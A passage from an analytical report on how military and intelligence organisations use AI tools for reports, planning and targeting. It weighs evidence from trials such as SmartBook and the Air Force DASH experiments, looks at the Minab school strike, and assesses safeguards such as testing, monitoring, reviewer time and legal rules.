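The report's example is a surveillance team following a suspected spy, who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. Summarizing this as driving "evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool give the observations first, with quotations and citations. It could then add that such driving may be an attempt to escape surveillance, citing a source that describes the technique. If a later report found that someone else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusions about the suspect. To meet the standard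 on alternatives, it would also need to offer another plausible explanation, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it was less convincing.

McMahon chose these two standards because they suited a basic test with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. The report recommends running that test but gives no results, and says only that AI tools "may well" be able to meet the standards. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and current ones readily quote, cite and set out rival hypotheses when asked, so the format is a much smaller obstacle than it was. It is harder to ensure that each cited passage supports the sentence attached to it.

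McMahon also proposed amending ICD 203, which did not mention AI. Analysts who used generative tools would have to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The directive already calls for analysts to describe their methods, which could include the use of AI, but analysts may not know that software sorted or selected the material before it reached them.

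### SmartBook's trial with analysts

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that drafts situation reports from news articles. The program groups the articles into major events within two-week periods. A language model, GPT-4, then writes questions about each event, such as why a government acted or what might happen next. Smaller models find passages that answer each question and check their relevance. GPT-4 summarises the best five with citations, so readers can trace each claim to its source article.

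Ten analysts with one to ten years' experience in military intelligence reporting tried SmartBook, along with two decision-makers who had served on Canadian government boards. The analysts were sceptical at first and checked whether the sources were authentic and whether SmartBook had represented the context correctly. They checked less as they became familiar with it, as they might with a new colleague. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, three felt they needed to do more, and two said their trust depended on how much harm wrong information could cause.

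A separate review of SmartBook's text gives reason to doubt that the analysts should have relaxed. About 97 per cent of its sentences had citations, but an automated check found that the cited passages fully supported only about 69 per cent of sentences. About 65 per cent of the citations were relevant. The checking software makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate. Still, if the poorly supported sentences were evenly scattered, an analyst who checked five sentences at random would have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one without full support. Either the analysts checked very few sentences or they accepted looser support than the automated check did.

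Gangi Reddy and colleagues also asked an expert analyst to edit 94 summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15 per cent unchanged. Across all the summaries, the analyst added text equal to about half the original and deleted only 2.3 per cent. Among the summaries that needed work, the most common fault was missing information, but 18.6 per cent contained inaccuracies.

The low deletion rate suggests that the first drafts are useful, but it is a poor measure of error. In the same study, a rival system that combined web search with a language model reported that "Russia and Ukraine" had been using Iranian-made drones. Deleting two words would correct the sentence, but an analyst who missed the error would report that Ukraine was using Iranian weapons.

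SmartBook also displayed a rating of each news outlet's political bias but did not assess its credibility, so it would fall short of the directive's first standard even if every citation were perfect. The error rates are for GPT-4 and its predecessor and should not be applied to current models. The finding that analysts checked less over time may stay relevant for longer, since people have even less reason to keep checking a better model.

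Fluent writing makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Readers can often tell from the gaps and clumsy reasoning in a draft that a colleague doesn't understand the subject. A generated draft can sound coherent and confident whether or not the evidence supports it, and a model can produce a dozen convincing but wrong hypotheses as easily as one. A model can also influence the analysis before anyone starts writing. An analyst who asks it for the likely reasons for a troop movement may carefully compare the five it lists without considering any others.

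### Turning the standards into ratings for software

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies ICD 203 to software. A group in a programme sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security devised it in 2019. It rates a tool from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on nine criteria, one for each tradecraft standard.

In *PADTHAI-MM*, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the scorecard into a design method. Developers decide what the tool is for, set a target rating on each criterion and design features to reach it. People outside the team then rate mock-ups and, later, working prototypes. Cohen and colleagues tried the method on READIT, a reporting assistant they first planned as a tool for summarising social media posts about security threats. The table shows some of the features they chose for each standard.

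| What ICD 203 asks of a report | MAST criterion | Features planned for READIT |
|---|---|---|
| Describe sources, data and methods | Sourcing | Original posts beside the summaries |
| Explain uncertainty | Uncertainty | An alert when the data are unreliable |
| Separate information from judgment | Distinguishing | An estimate of whether a post is machine-made disinformation |
| Analyse alternatives | Analysis of alternatives | A prompt to try other search words |
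| Be relevant to the customer | Customer relevance | The most influential posts, word clouds |
| Argue clearly and logically | Logical argumentation | Summaries ranked by significance |
| Explain changes in judgment | Consistency | A comparison of summaries from different sessions |
| Make accurate judgments | Accuracy | Dates and diagnostic information about the data |
| Use effective visuals | Visualization | Charts and network graphs |

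Some of these features fall well short of the standard they represent. Another search may find different posts, but it does not evaluate a rival hypothesis. Dates and diagnostics help a user judge the data, but they do not show how often the summaries are right. A tool could therefore be rated highly for accuracy even if no one had measured its error rate.

In the first test, 43 people recruited online watched a demonstration of one of two designs. Those who saw the version with the extra features rated it higher on eight of the nine criteria and trusted it more. But the team could not find suitable social media data to build it, so they redesigned READIT to summarise fictitious news reports about possible terrorist activity.

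In the second test, 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used a working prototype to look for signs of a planned attack. The researchers randomly assigned each analyst to one of two versions. The "High-MAST" version let users open the original documents, explore groups of related topics and read about how the tool worked. The "Low-MAST" version had little beyond what the task required.

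The analysts again rated the fuller version higher on eight criteria. Their trust was significantly higher in only one respect, the tool's purpose, which Lee and See describe as knowing what the designers built it to do. The analysts with the fuller version also took about ten minutes longer on average. Cohen and colleagues caution that higher ratings and greater trust do not necessarily lead to better performance.

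Those ten minutes may have been useful if the analysts read the documents behind the summaries, but they may have been clicking through charts instead. With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the experiment could miss all but large differences, so it does not rule out a benefit to accuracy. It does show that analysts can judge a tool to be closer to their standards even when it takes them longer and has not been shown to improve their conclusions.

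### What senior officials need to know

An analyst who understands a tool's limits still has to explain them to the decision-maker. Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, examined how to do this in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for two British intelligence organisations. Thirty people, including analysts and other officials, took part in interviews and focus groups. Another 16 people, all senior officials, took part in an exercise about election security that used invented results from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

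The officials examined the AI-supported intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose results nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They would open an investigation based on its output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

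The two Canadian decision-makers who tried SmartBook wanted fast, readable summaries and treated the transparency of sources as secondary. Their priorities differed from those of the British officials, perhaps because the Canadians were learning about events while the British officials were deciding what to do. The British officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

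Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers. The main assessment should make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, and details of the system's performance should be available on request. To produce the assessment, analysts would start with measures such as error rates, precision and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historical consistency, and combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help them choose the standard words that British assessments use for probability.

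A single rating is easy for a busy minister to use, but it can hide the most important fact, which is how reliable the detector is in the conditions at the time. Suppose one detector is right 80 per cent of the time in all weather, while another is right 95 per cent of the time under clear skies and 50 per cent under cloud. If one day in three is cloudy, both average 80 per cent. On a cloudy day, the minister needs to know which detector produced the report. As with Simpson's target recogniser, the rating has to describe performance in the conditions in which the report's data were collected, even if fewer test results support it.

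Most participants thought that a final report usually needed to say only that AI had been used. If software only helped corroborate a source, a longer explanation could distract the reader, and details about a tool might lead officials to give it too much weight. Hughes and colleagues leave the analyst responsible for accounting for the tool's limitations. They suggest optional expert briefings before major decisions that depend on AI-supported intelligence.

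### Subtle errors in the Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force encountered plausible but wrong outputs in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools wrote plans instead of intelligence reports, but the people checking the plans faced much the same problem as analysts checking reports.

In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, the tools had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. They produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle. Claude gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that chose an infrared-guided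 weapon without allowing for cloud.

Anyone would notice the mistake in a plan to send tanks on an air mission. The mistake in the infrared plan is harder to spot because the weapon is real, the aircraft is suitable, the target is genuine, and these details are all consistent with one another. Only someone who knows how the weapon finds its target and considers the weather will notice it. Reading the plan more carefully may not help, because the plan leaves out the fact needed to spot the mistake.

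The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* was more favourable, and reported that the software was about as accurate as humans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and at 90 per cent 600 would be. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice a commander would look at only a few, so the tool would also have to rank the invalid ones low.

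The third trial, in September 2025, had much better results. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those by human staff, who took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant statements that a model invents.

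The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. The organisers gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft, and deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the human planners often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance for its software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

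The third trial also did not fully retest the error that the general had described. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not properly include weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, by hand. The 97 per cent is still a remarkable result for the problems in the trial, but it is weak evidence that the tool would account for clouds.

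Participants' trust grew, as it had with SmartBook. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. It is sensible to treat a draft with visible gaps that way. A tool that is right 97 per cent of the time could be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who has approved 30 good plans in a row may stop expecting a bad one.

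Later rounds have tested more complicated work. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third wrote the plans. One captain said a team could now complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the volume and quality of the plans increased in the second week, after developers acted on the operators' criticism. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, but analysis of the data was continuing.

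When tools are chained together, their errors can also add up. If each of three steps is right 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. The person at the end may see only the finished plan, even if the mistake was made in the first step.

Another round followed in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the round collected data on operators' workload and tested whether competing companies' tools could run in one system. The accounts of the 2026 rounds describe faster and better-integrated tools but include no viability rate to compare with the 97 per cent.

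### The case for generated reports

Many human-written reports come from tired people with a deadline, but critics sometimes compare machine-written reports with the work of a careful analyst who has plenty of time. Participants in the Turing Institute study said that time pressure forces analysts to search only the sources that seem most relevant. Software can search far more sources, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use it could breach the British standard that analysis be comprehensive.

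A generated report can also be easier to check than one by a hurried analyst, who may write from memory and leave out the references. A program can attach a source to every sentence, and a second program can test whether the source supports it. An automated check of this kind found many weak citations in SmartBook, but few agencies could say what share of the sentences in their own hurried reports would pass the same test.

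Software can also be more consistent, applying the same format and definitions of probability to the first report of a shift and the fortieth. It can compare a new judgment with every earlier one and point out what has changed, which ICD 203 requires and people easily forget to do. The third Air Force trial supports this argument, since much of the best tool's advantage came from keeping all the background material available. Software will also repeat a mistake in every report, but a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than 40 different ones.

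Participants in the Turing Institute study also wanted AI to challenge human assessments by offering other explanations and comparing secret reporting with public sources. This may be the best use for a model whose conclusions an analyst would hesitate to sign, because checking a wrong objection takes only a few minutes and a correct one can prevent a serious error. A program that searched public sources for every site on the target list might have found the school in Minab before the strike.

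## Safeguards proposed for contested conditions

No single safeguard would have prevented all the failures in these cases. A test on overhead images might have revealed that the Air Force's target recogniser was overconfident, but it would not have corrected the old record of the school in Minab. Every safeguard also takes time or staff or causes some targets to be missed, and a force under attack is already short of time and staff.

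### Testing against realistic threats

A realistic test exposes software to the conditions it would face in war. Testers jam its links, put decoys in the scene, change the sensor and the viewing angle, and record how its errors and confidence scores change. This can reveal weaknesses that developers miss when they test a model on images held back from its training collection.

The Air Force asked the National Academies to assess whether its test centre could test AI. Their 2023 study warned that methods from 70 years of flight testing do not transfer directly, because AI depends on its data, gives probabilistic answers and has workings that are hard to inspect. The study also noted that testers can examine a single component, such as a target detector, largely by itself, but in a system that combines several, such as Project Maven, an error in one component may spread to the others. If the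 system has a chat interface, a full test also has to include the users, because they may expect the software to share their task as a colleague would.

In RAND's desert trial, printed patterns failed although their digital versions had worked. This shows why field tests are worth doing, even though they require aircraft, test ranges and convincing decoys. The National Academies did not specify how much testing is enough, and thought it would depend on urgency, risk and users' needs.

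The main objection to testing is that an enemy adapts, so a test with last year's camouflage may not cover this year's. Test results are therefore most useful when testers report the conditions and date, and repeat the tests as the enemy changes its methods.

Since 2023 the Pentagon has written more rules for testing AI and reduced the staff who could apply them. It issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defence bill in the Senate would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work against "adaptive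 adversaries".

### Approval and labelling of image models

In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models. Reviewers assess each model against a common standard, so analysts do not have to rely on a colleague's recommendation or a contractor's demonstration. The agency has also begun to label some products that software made without human involvement.

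Readers can't judge how far to rely on a product from a mark that only shows how it was made. A more useful label would list the sensors, viewing angles and terrain in the test, along with the detection rate, precision and date. The Air Force's target recogniser might have carried the label "tested on single missiles, oblique view". Software could then compare the conditions in each new image with those on the label and warn the analyst when they differ.

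Accreditation takes time and applies to one version of a model. The developers who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps changed their software in cycles of about 90 days. If a review took 30 days, soldiers would spend a third of each cycle waiting for the new version or using it without approval. No public evidence yet shows that accreditation reduces analysts' errors. It could increase them if analysts trust a model for every task because it was approved for one.

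### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means checking a sample of a model's outputs during use. It can catch a decline in performance caused by weather, new equipment or enemy camouflage after the model has passed its tests. The exercises at the 18th Airborne Corps provide some support for monitoring, since soldiers noticed failing algorithms and switched them off while a separate contractor ran continuous tests.

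Monitors must check more reports to detect a smaller fall in a detector's accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of its reports were right when the agency approved it. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, monitors must check about 85 reports for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 80 per cent, and about 315 for the same chance of detecting a fall to 85 per cent. A busy unit could check either number within days.

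Misses take much more work to monitor, because someone has to search the images that the detector left unmarked. In the earlier example of 10,000 image tiles and 20 launchers, the detector missed two launchers in good conditions, or one in about 4,900 unmarked tiles, and 14 in bad conditions, or one in about 700. Even in bad conditions, an auditor could search several hundred unmarked tiles and find no launchers.

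Monitors also need to know the truth, which in war may be established late or never. NATO's count of tanks in Kosovo was still disputed after months of work. The Senate bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would at least preserve cases such as the false threat report on the aircraft carrier. However, a Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that funding had ended for an existing platform that managed data on civilian harm, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting.

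### Access to raw data

An analyst who can see the original image or signal can question a false alarm and sometimes find an object the software missed. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews, in which some users complained that their upgraded display no longer showed the raw data. Based on that complaint, Dorton and Stanley posed two questions for developers: what raw data might users need to verify an output, and how can the display show the data only when needed?

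Analysts who recheck everything lose the time that automation saved. Weak communication links are another obstacle. When a link can't carry a full image, a drone might still be able to send a small crop around each detection. A crop of 200 by 200 pixels contains 1/2,500 of the pixels in an image of 10,000 by 10,000.

A cropped image can help an analyst reject a false alarm, but not find objects the detector missed elsewhere in the frame. Cropping may also remove surroundings that would expose a decoy, such as the calm tow truck driver beside the wooden Patriot. The drone could store the full images for later inspection, which would help with monitoring but not with urgent decisions.

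### Letting the software abstain

A classifier can abstain by returning "unknown" and passing the image to a person instead of choosing a category. The simplest method is to set a minimum confidence score. Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 objects and gets 800 right. With this minimum, it labels only 700 of them and gets 665 right, so its accuracy on the objects it labels rises from 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must then examine the other 300, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

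On the aircraft carrier, a label meaning "not enough evidence" would have been harder to mistake for an identification than the software's worst-case label.

The method depends on scores that fall when the model is likely to be wrong, so it would probably have helped little with the Air Force's overconfident recogniser. A separate check for unfamiliar images could help, but an enemy can exploit that too. If the enemy used cheap paint to make every truck look unfamiliar, the check would send every truck to the analysts. A force needs to plan in advance for receiving more images than analysts can review, including which images they will examine first and what happens to the rest.

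### Confirmation from an independent source

Requiring a second source protects against errors that only one sensor makes. In the earlier example with two sensors and 100 launchers, the rule would cut false alarms from 396 to about 16, but it would miss 16 of the 80 launchers that one sensor reports. The rule therefore suits a force that fears hitting the wrong target better than it suits a city within range of the missed launchers.

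A mobile launcher may also leave before the second report arrives. An enemy who knows the rule can protect every launcher by jamming one of the two sensors. Commanders will want exceptions and should decide beforehand who may grant them and on what evidence.

The rule also depends on the sources being independent. A fused display should show where each report came from, so that an analyst can notice when two reports rely on the same navigation receiver or old database entry.

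### Minutes per target

Officials often respond to worries about automated targeting by promising that a person will review every target. The value of that promise depends on how many reviewers there are. Twenty review posts staffed around the clock provide 28,800 minutes of work a day (20 × 24 × 60).

| Targets per day | Minutes per target, one reviewer | Minutes per target, two independent reviewers |
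|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96 | 48 |
| 1,000 | about 29 | about 14 |
| 5,000 | under 6 | under 3 |

The first row is close to the average rate of strikes in the first weeks of the war with Iran. The last row is the number of targets Maven can reportedly process. Twenty posts need 60 people on eight-hour shifts, and the table makes no allowance for breaks, illness or waiting for files to open. Keeping 29 minutes for each of 5,000 targets would take 100 posts and 300 people.

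A command could instead divide its review time unevenly. If reviewers gave 40 minutes to each of the 500 most doubtful of 5,000 targets, they would have just under two minutes for each of the others. This works only if the doubtful targets are the dangerous ones. Officials were confident that the Minab site was military, so it would probably have received the shorter review.

Fixed targets allow more time because staff can review them before a war starts. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers would normally check such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Over 48 hours, 20 posts could give 1,000 targets about 58 minutes each. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a version of Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that Maven condensed into minutes much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in past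 conflicts. A command could use the saved time to check its target list or lengthen it.

### What a reviewer must be able to see and refuse

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn objected that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

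For approval to be a real check, a reviewer needs to see at least:

- a recent image of the site beside an older one, with the date of each;
- the source of each claim about the target, and the date when someone last verified it;
- any report that conflicts with the classification, including notes held outside the target database;
- the software's test results in similar conditions, and a plain statement of what it did not check.

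The reviewer must also be able to block a target's approval without first proving that it is civilian. If review time runs out, a fixed target should drop off the list instead of being approved automatically. That default would be wrong for an incoming missile, because waiting can be fatal.

Commanders can test whether the check works. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to measure how many the screeners notice. A targeting staff could similarly plant false records and count how many the reviewers reject. The test would have to run in a training copy of the system, or with safeguards that prevent any planted record from reaching a weapon.

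Reviewers need enough training to understand what they see. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts should know which questions an AI tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and whether its output is a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal claim. They do not need to know how to build the tool. Ellison does not test this training. The half-hour lesson that helped intelligence analysts recognise genuine photographs is better evidence that short instruction can work, though only for one narrow task.

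Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, also called for special training for targeting and intelligence staff, Military Times reported. He warned that a small change in a statistical model's input can produce a very different output, and that investigators may be unable to work out why. A reviewer who has only used ordinary software may not expect either problem.

### Software that re-checks old intelligence

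After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the claim rests on one anonymous source, who gave no count of the errors found, the errors missed or the accurate records wrongly flagged.

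Outside data could strengthen such a check. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. Image-comparison software could also check targets against satellite images. Running it on every fixed target would avoid relying on a reviewer to notice something odd, but it would take more computing and produce more false flags.

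False alarms can take up a large share of the reviewers' time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the software flags 90 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers receive 140 flags, of which 95 are false alarms. At half an hour each, the 140 flags take 70 hours to review, or about a seventh of the daily hours of 20 posts staffed around the clock.

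The greater danger is that staff move their misplaced trust from Maven to the re-checking tool. Suppose that reviewers working alone would catch 30 of the 50 wrong records, and that the tool catches 25. If the reviewers stay as careful as before, they catch 15 of the remaining 25 and leave 10. If they assume that unflagged records are sound and catch only a tenth of the remaining errors, about 22 wrong records stay on the list, compared with 20 without the tool. At that rate, the tool would have to catch about 56 per cent of the errors just to match the reviewers working alone.

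Stating a tool's limits clearly on the display could reduce this risk. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract's terms. An entry that reads "age of record not checked" corrects a user's assumption when it matters, which a contract clause cannot do.

An enemy can also manipulate a check that relies on public information, for example by marking a barracks as a school on an open map. A flag should therefore start an investigation, not automatically remove a target. Investigating a wrongly flagged barracks causes a delay, which is much easier to put right than a strike on a school that the check failed to flag.

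### Civilian-harm teams

Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm map the civilian surroundings of a site, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Biden administration expanded this work after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The teams' review had become routine but was never mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times, so leaving the teams out in 2026 broke no requirement.

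Hegseth's cuts removed about 90 per cent of the posts across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. The inspector general's review also found that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but the centre could exist without staff available to examine target lists.

It is hard to estimate how many deaths such teams prevent, because a cancelled strike leaves no casualties to count. The teams also slow planning, and supporters of a faster process can argue that commanders and their whole staff should share the responsibility. Shared responsibility works better when at least one named person has to look at each site and sign that they have done so. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October 2026, The Straits Times reported.

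### MITRE's questions for developers

Several of these safeguards depend on choices that developers make before anyone uses the software. Dorton and Stanley wrote ELATE, a list for MITRE, to bring users' experience into those choices. They drew 24 items from their own eight interviews, 34 from earlier research and 43 from 30 incidents in a public database of AI failures. After merging overlapping items, they had 53 in eight areas.

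Each item has a short title, at least two questions and a real example. Usually one question is about the system's future users and another is about its design. Dorton and Stanley chose this format because general principles give engineers too little to act on. They ask what a software team would do differently if told to make its AI "fair and governable".

The list takes little effort to use, and a question about raw data might have prevented the upgrade that angered its users. But a team can answer all 53 items without changing the product. The items also come from events that raised or lowered people's trust, and a design can raise trust without reducing errors. Dorton and Stanley call their method for using the list notional and say it needs more research. The list is best used to find problems early, with tests to check whether the developers have solved them.

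### Binding duties and guidance in late 2026

Some rules for military AI are law, some bind only the staff of one ministry, and some are political commitments or drafts.

| Rule | What it asks for | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Feasible steps to verify that a target is military | Binding on states |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Binding within the Pentagon, which can change it |
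| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | An "AI-first" force with work redesigned around AI | Departmental policy, not a safeguard |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Dependable AI, with named people responsible for its risks | Binding on defence staff where it is worded as direction; otherwise guidance |
| NATO's principles (2021) | Lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable, governable AI with less bias | Political commitment |
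| US defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Human supervision, records, testing and an incident repository | Draft |

The law of armed conflict applies whether a person or a program suggested the target. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the Minab school was a military target. The law does not specify how recent an image must be or how long a review must take, so armed forces have to set those requirements in their own rules.

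Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy, concerns weapons, but software that recommends a target to a person can shape the decision without being an autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association also points out that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate" judgment.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's publication on dependable AI, gives more practical instructions to the ministry's own staff and covers AI beyond weapons, as do NATO's six principles. Under one of these principles, governability, people should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles set no error rate or inspection schedule, and each ally decides how to apply them.

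The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 bill would require ways for operators to intervene or shut a system down, enough data for them to monitor it, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it alone, and would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its effect on the use of Maven would depend on whether the final definitions cover software that only recommends targets.

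Neither the directive nor the draft addresses Brian Hudson's complaint in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an AI-supported campaign causes grave civilian harm. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than two dozen senators sent a letter asking the Pentagon for an unclassified account of the Minab strike and a list of specific corrective actions. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this deadline would have little effect if officials could keep calling the report unfinished.

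International talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). The UN's working description of such weapons covers those that select and attack a target without human intervention, so a treaty using that description might not have applied to Maven.

Congressional negotiators were still working on the defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends. Democrats take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text behind the Senate's AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Reed could then reintroduce the provisions, but they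 would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
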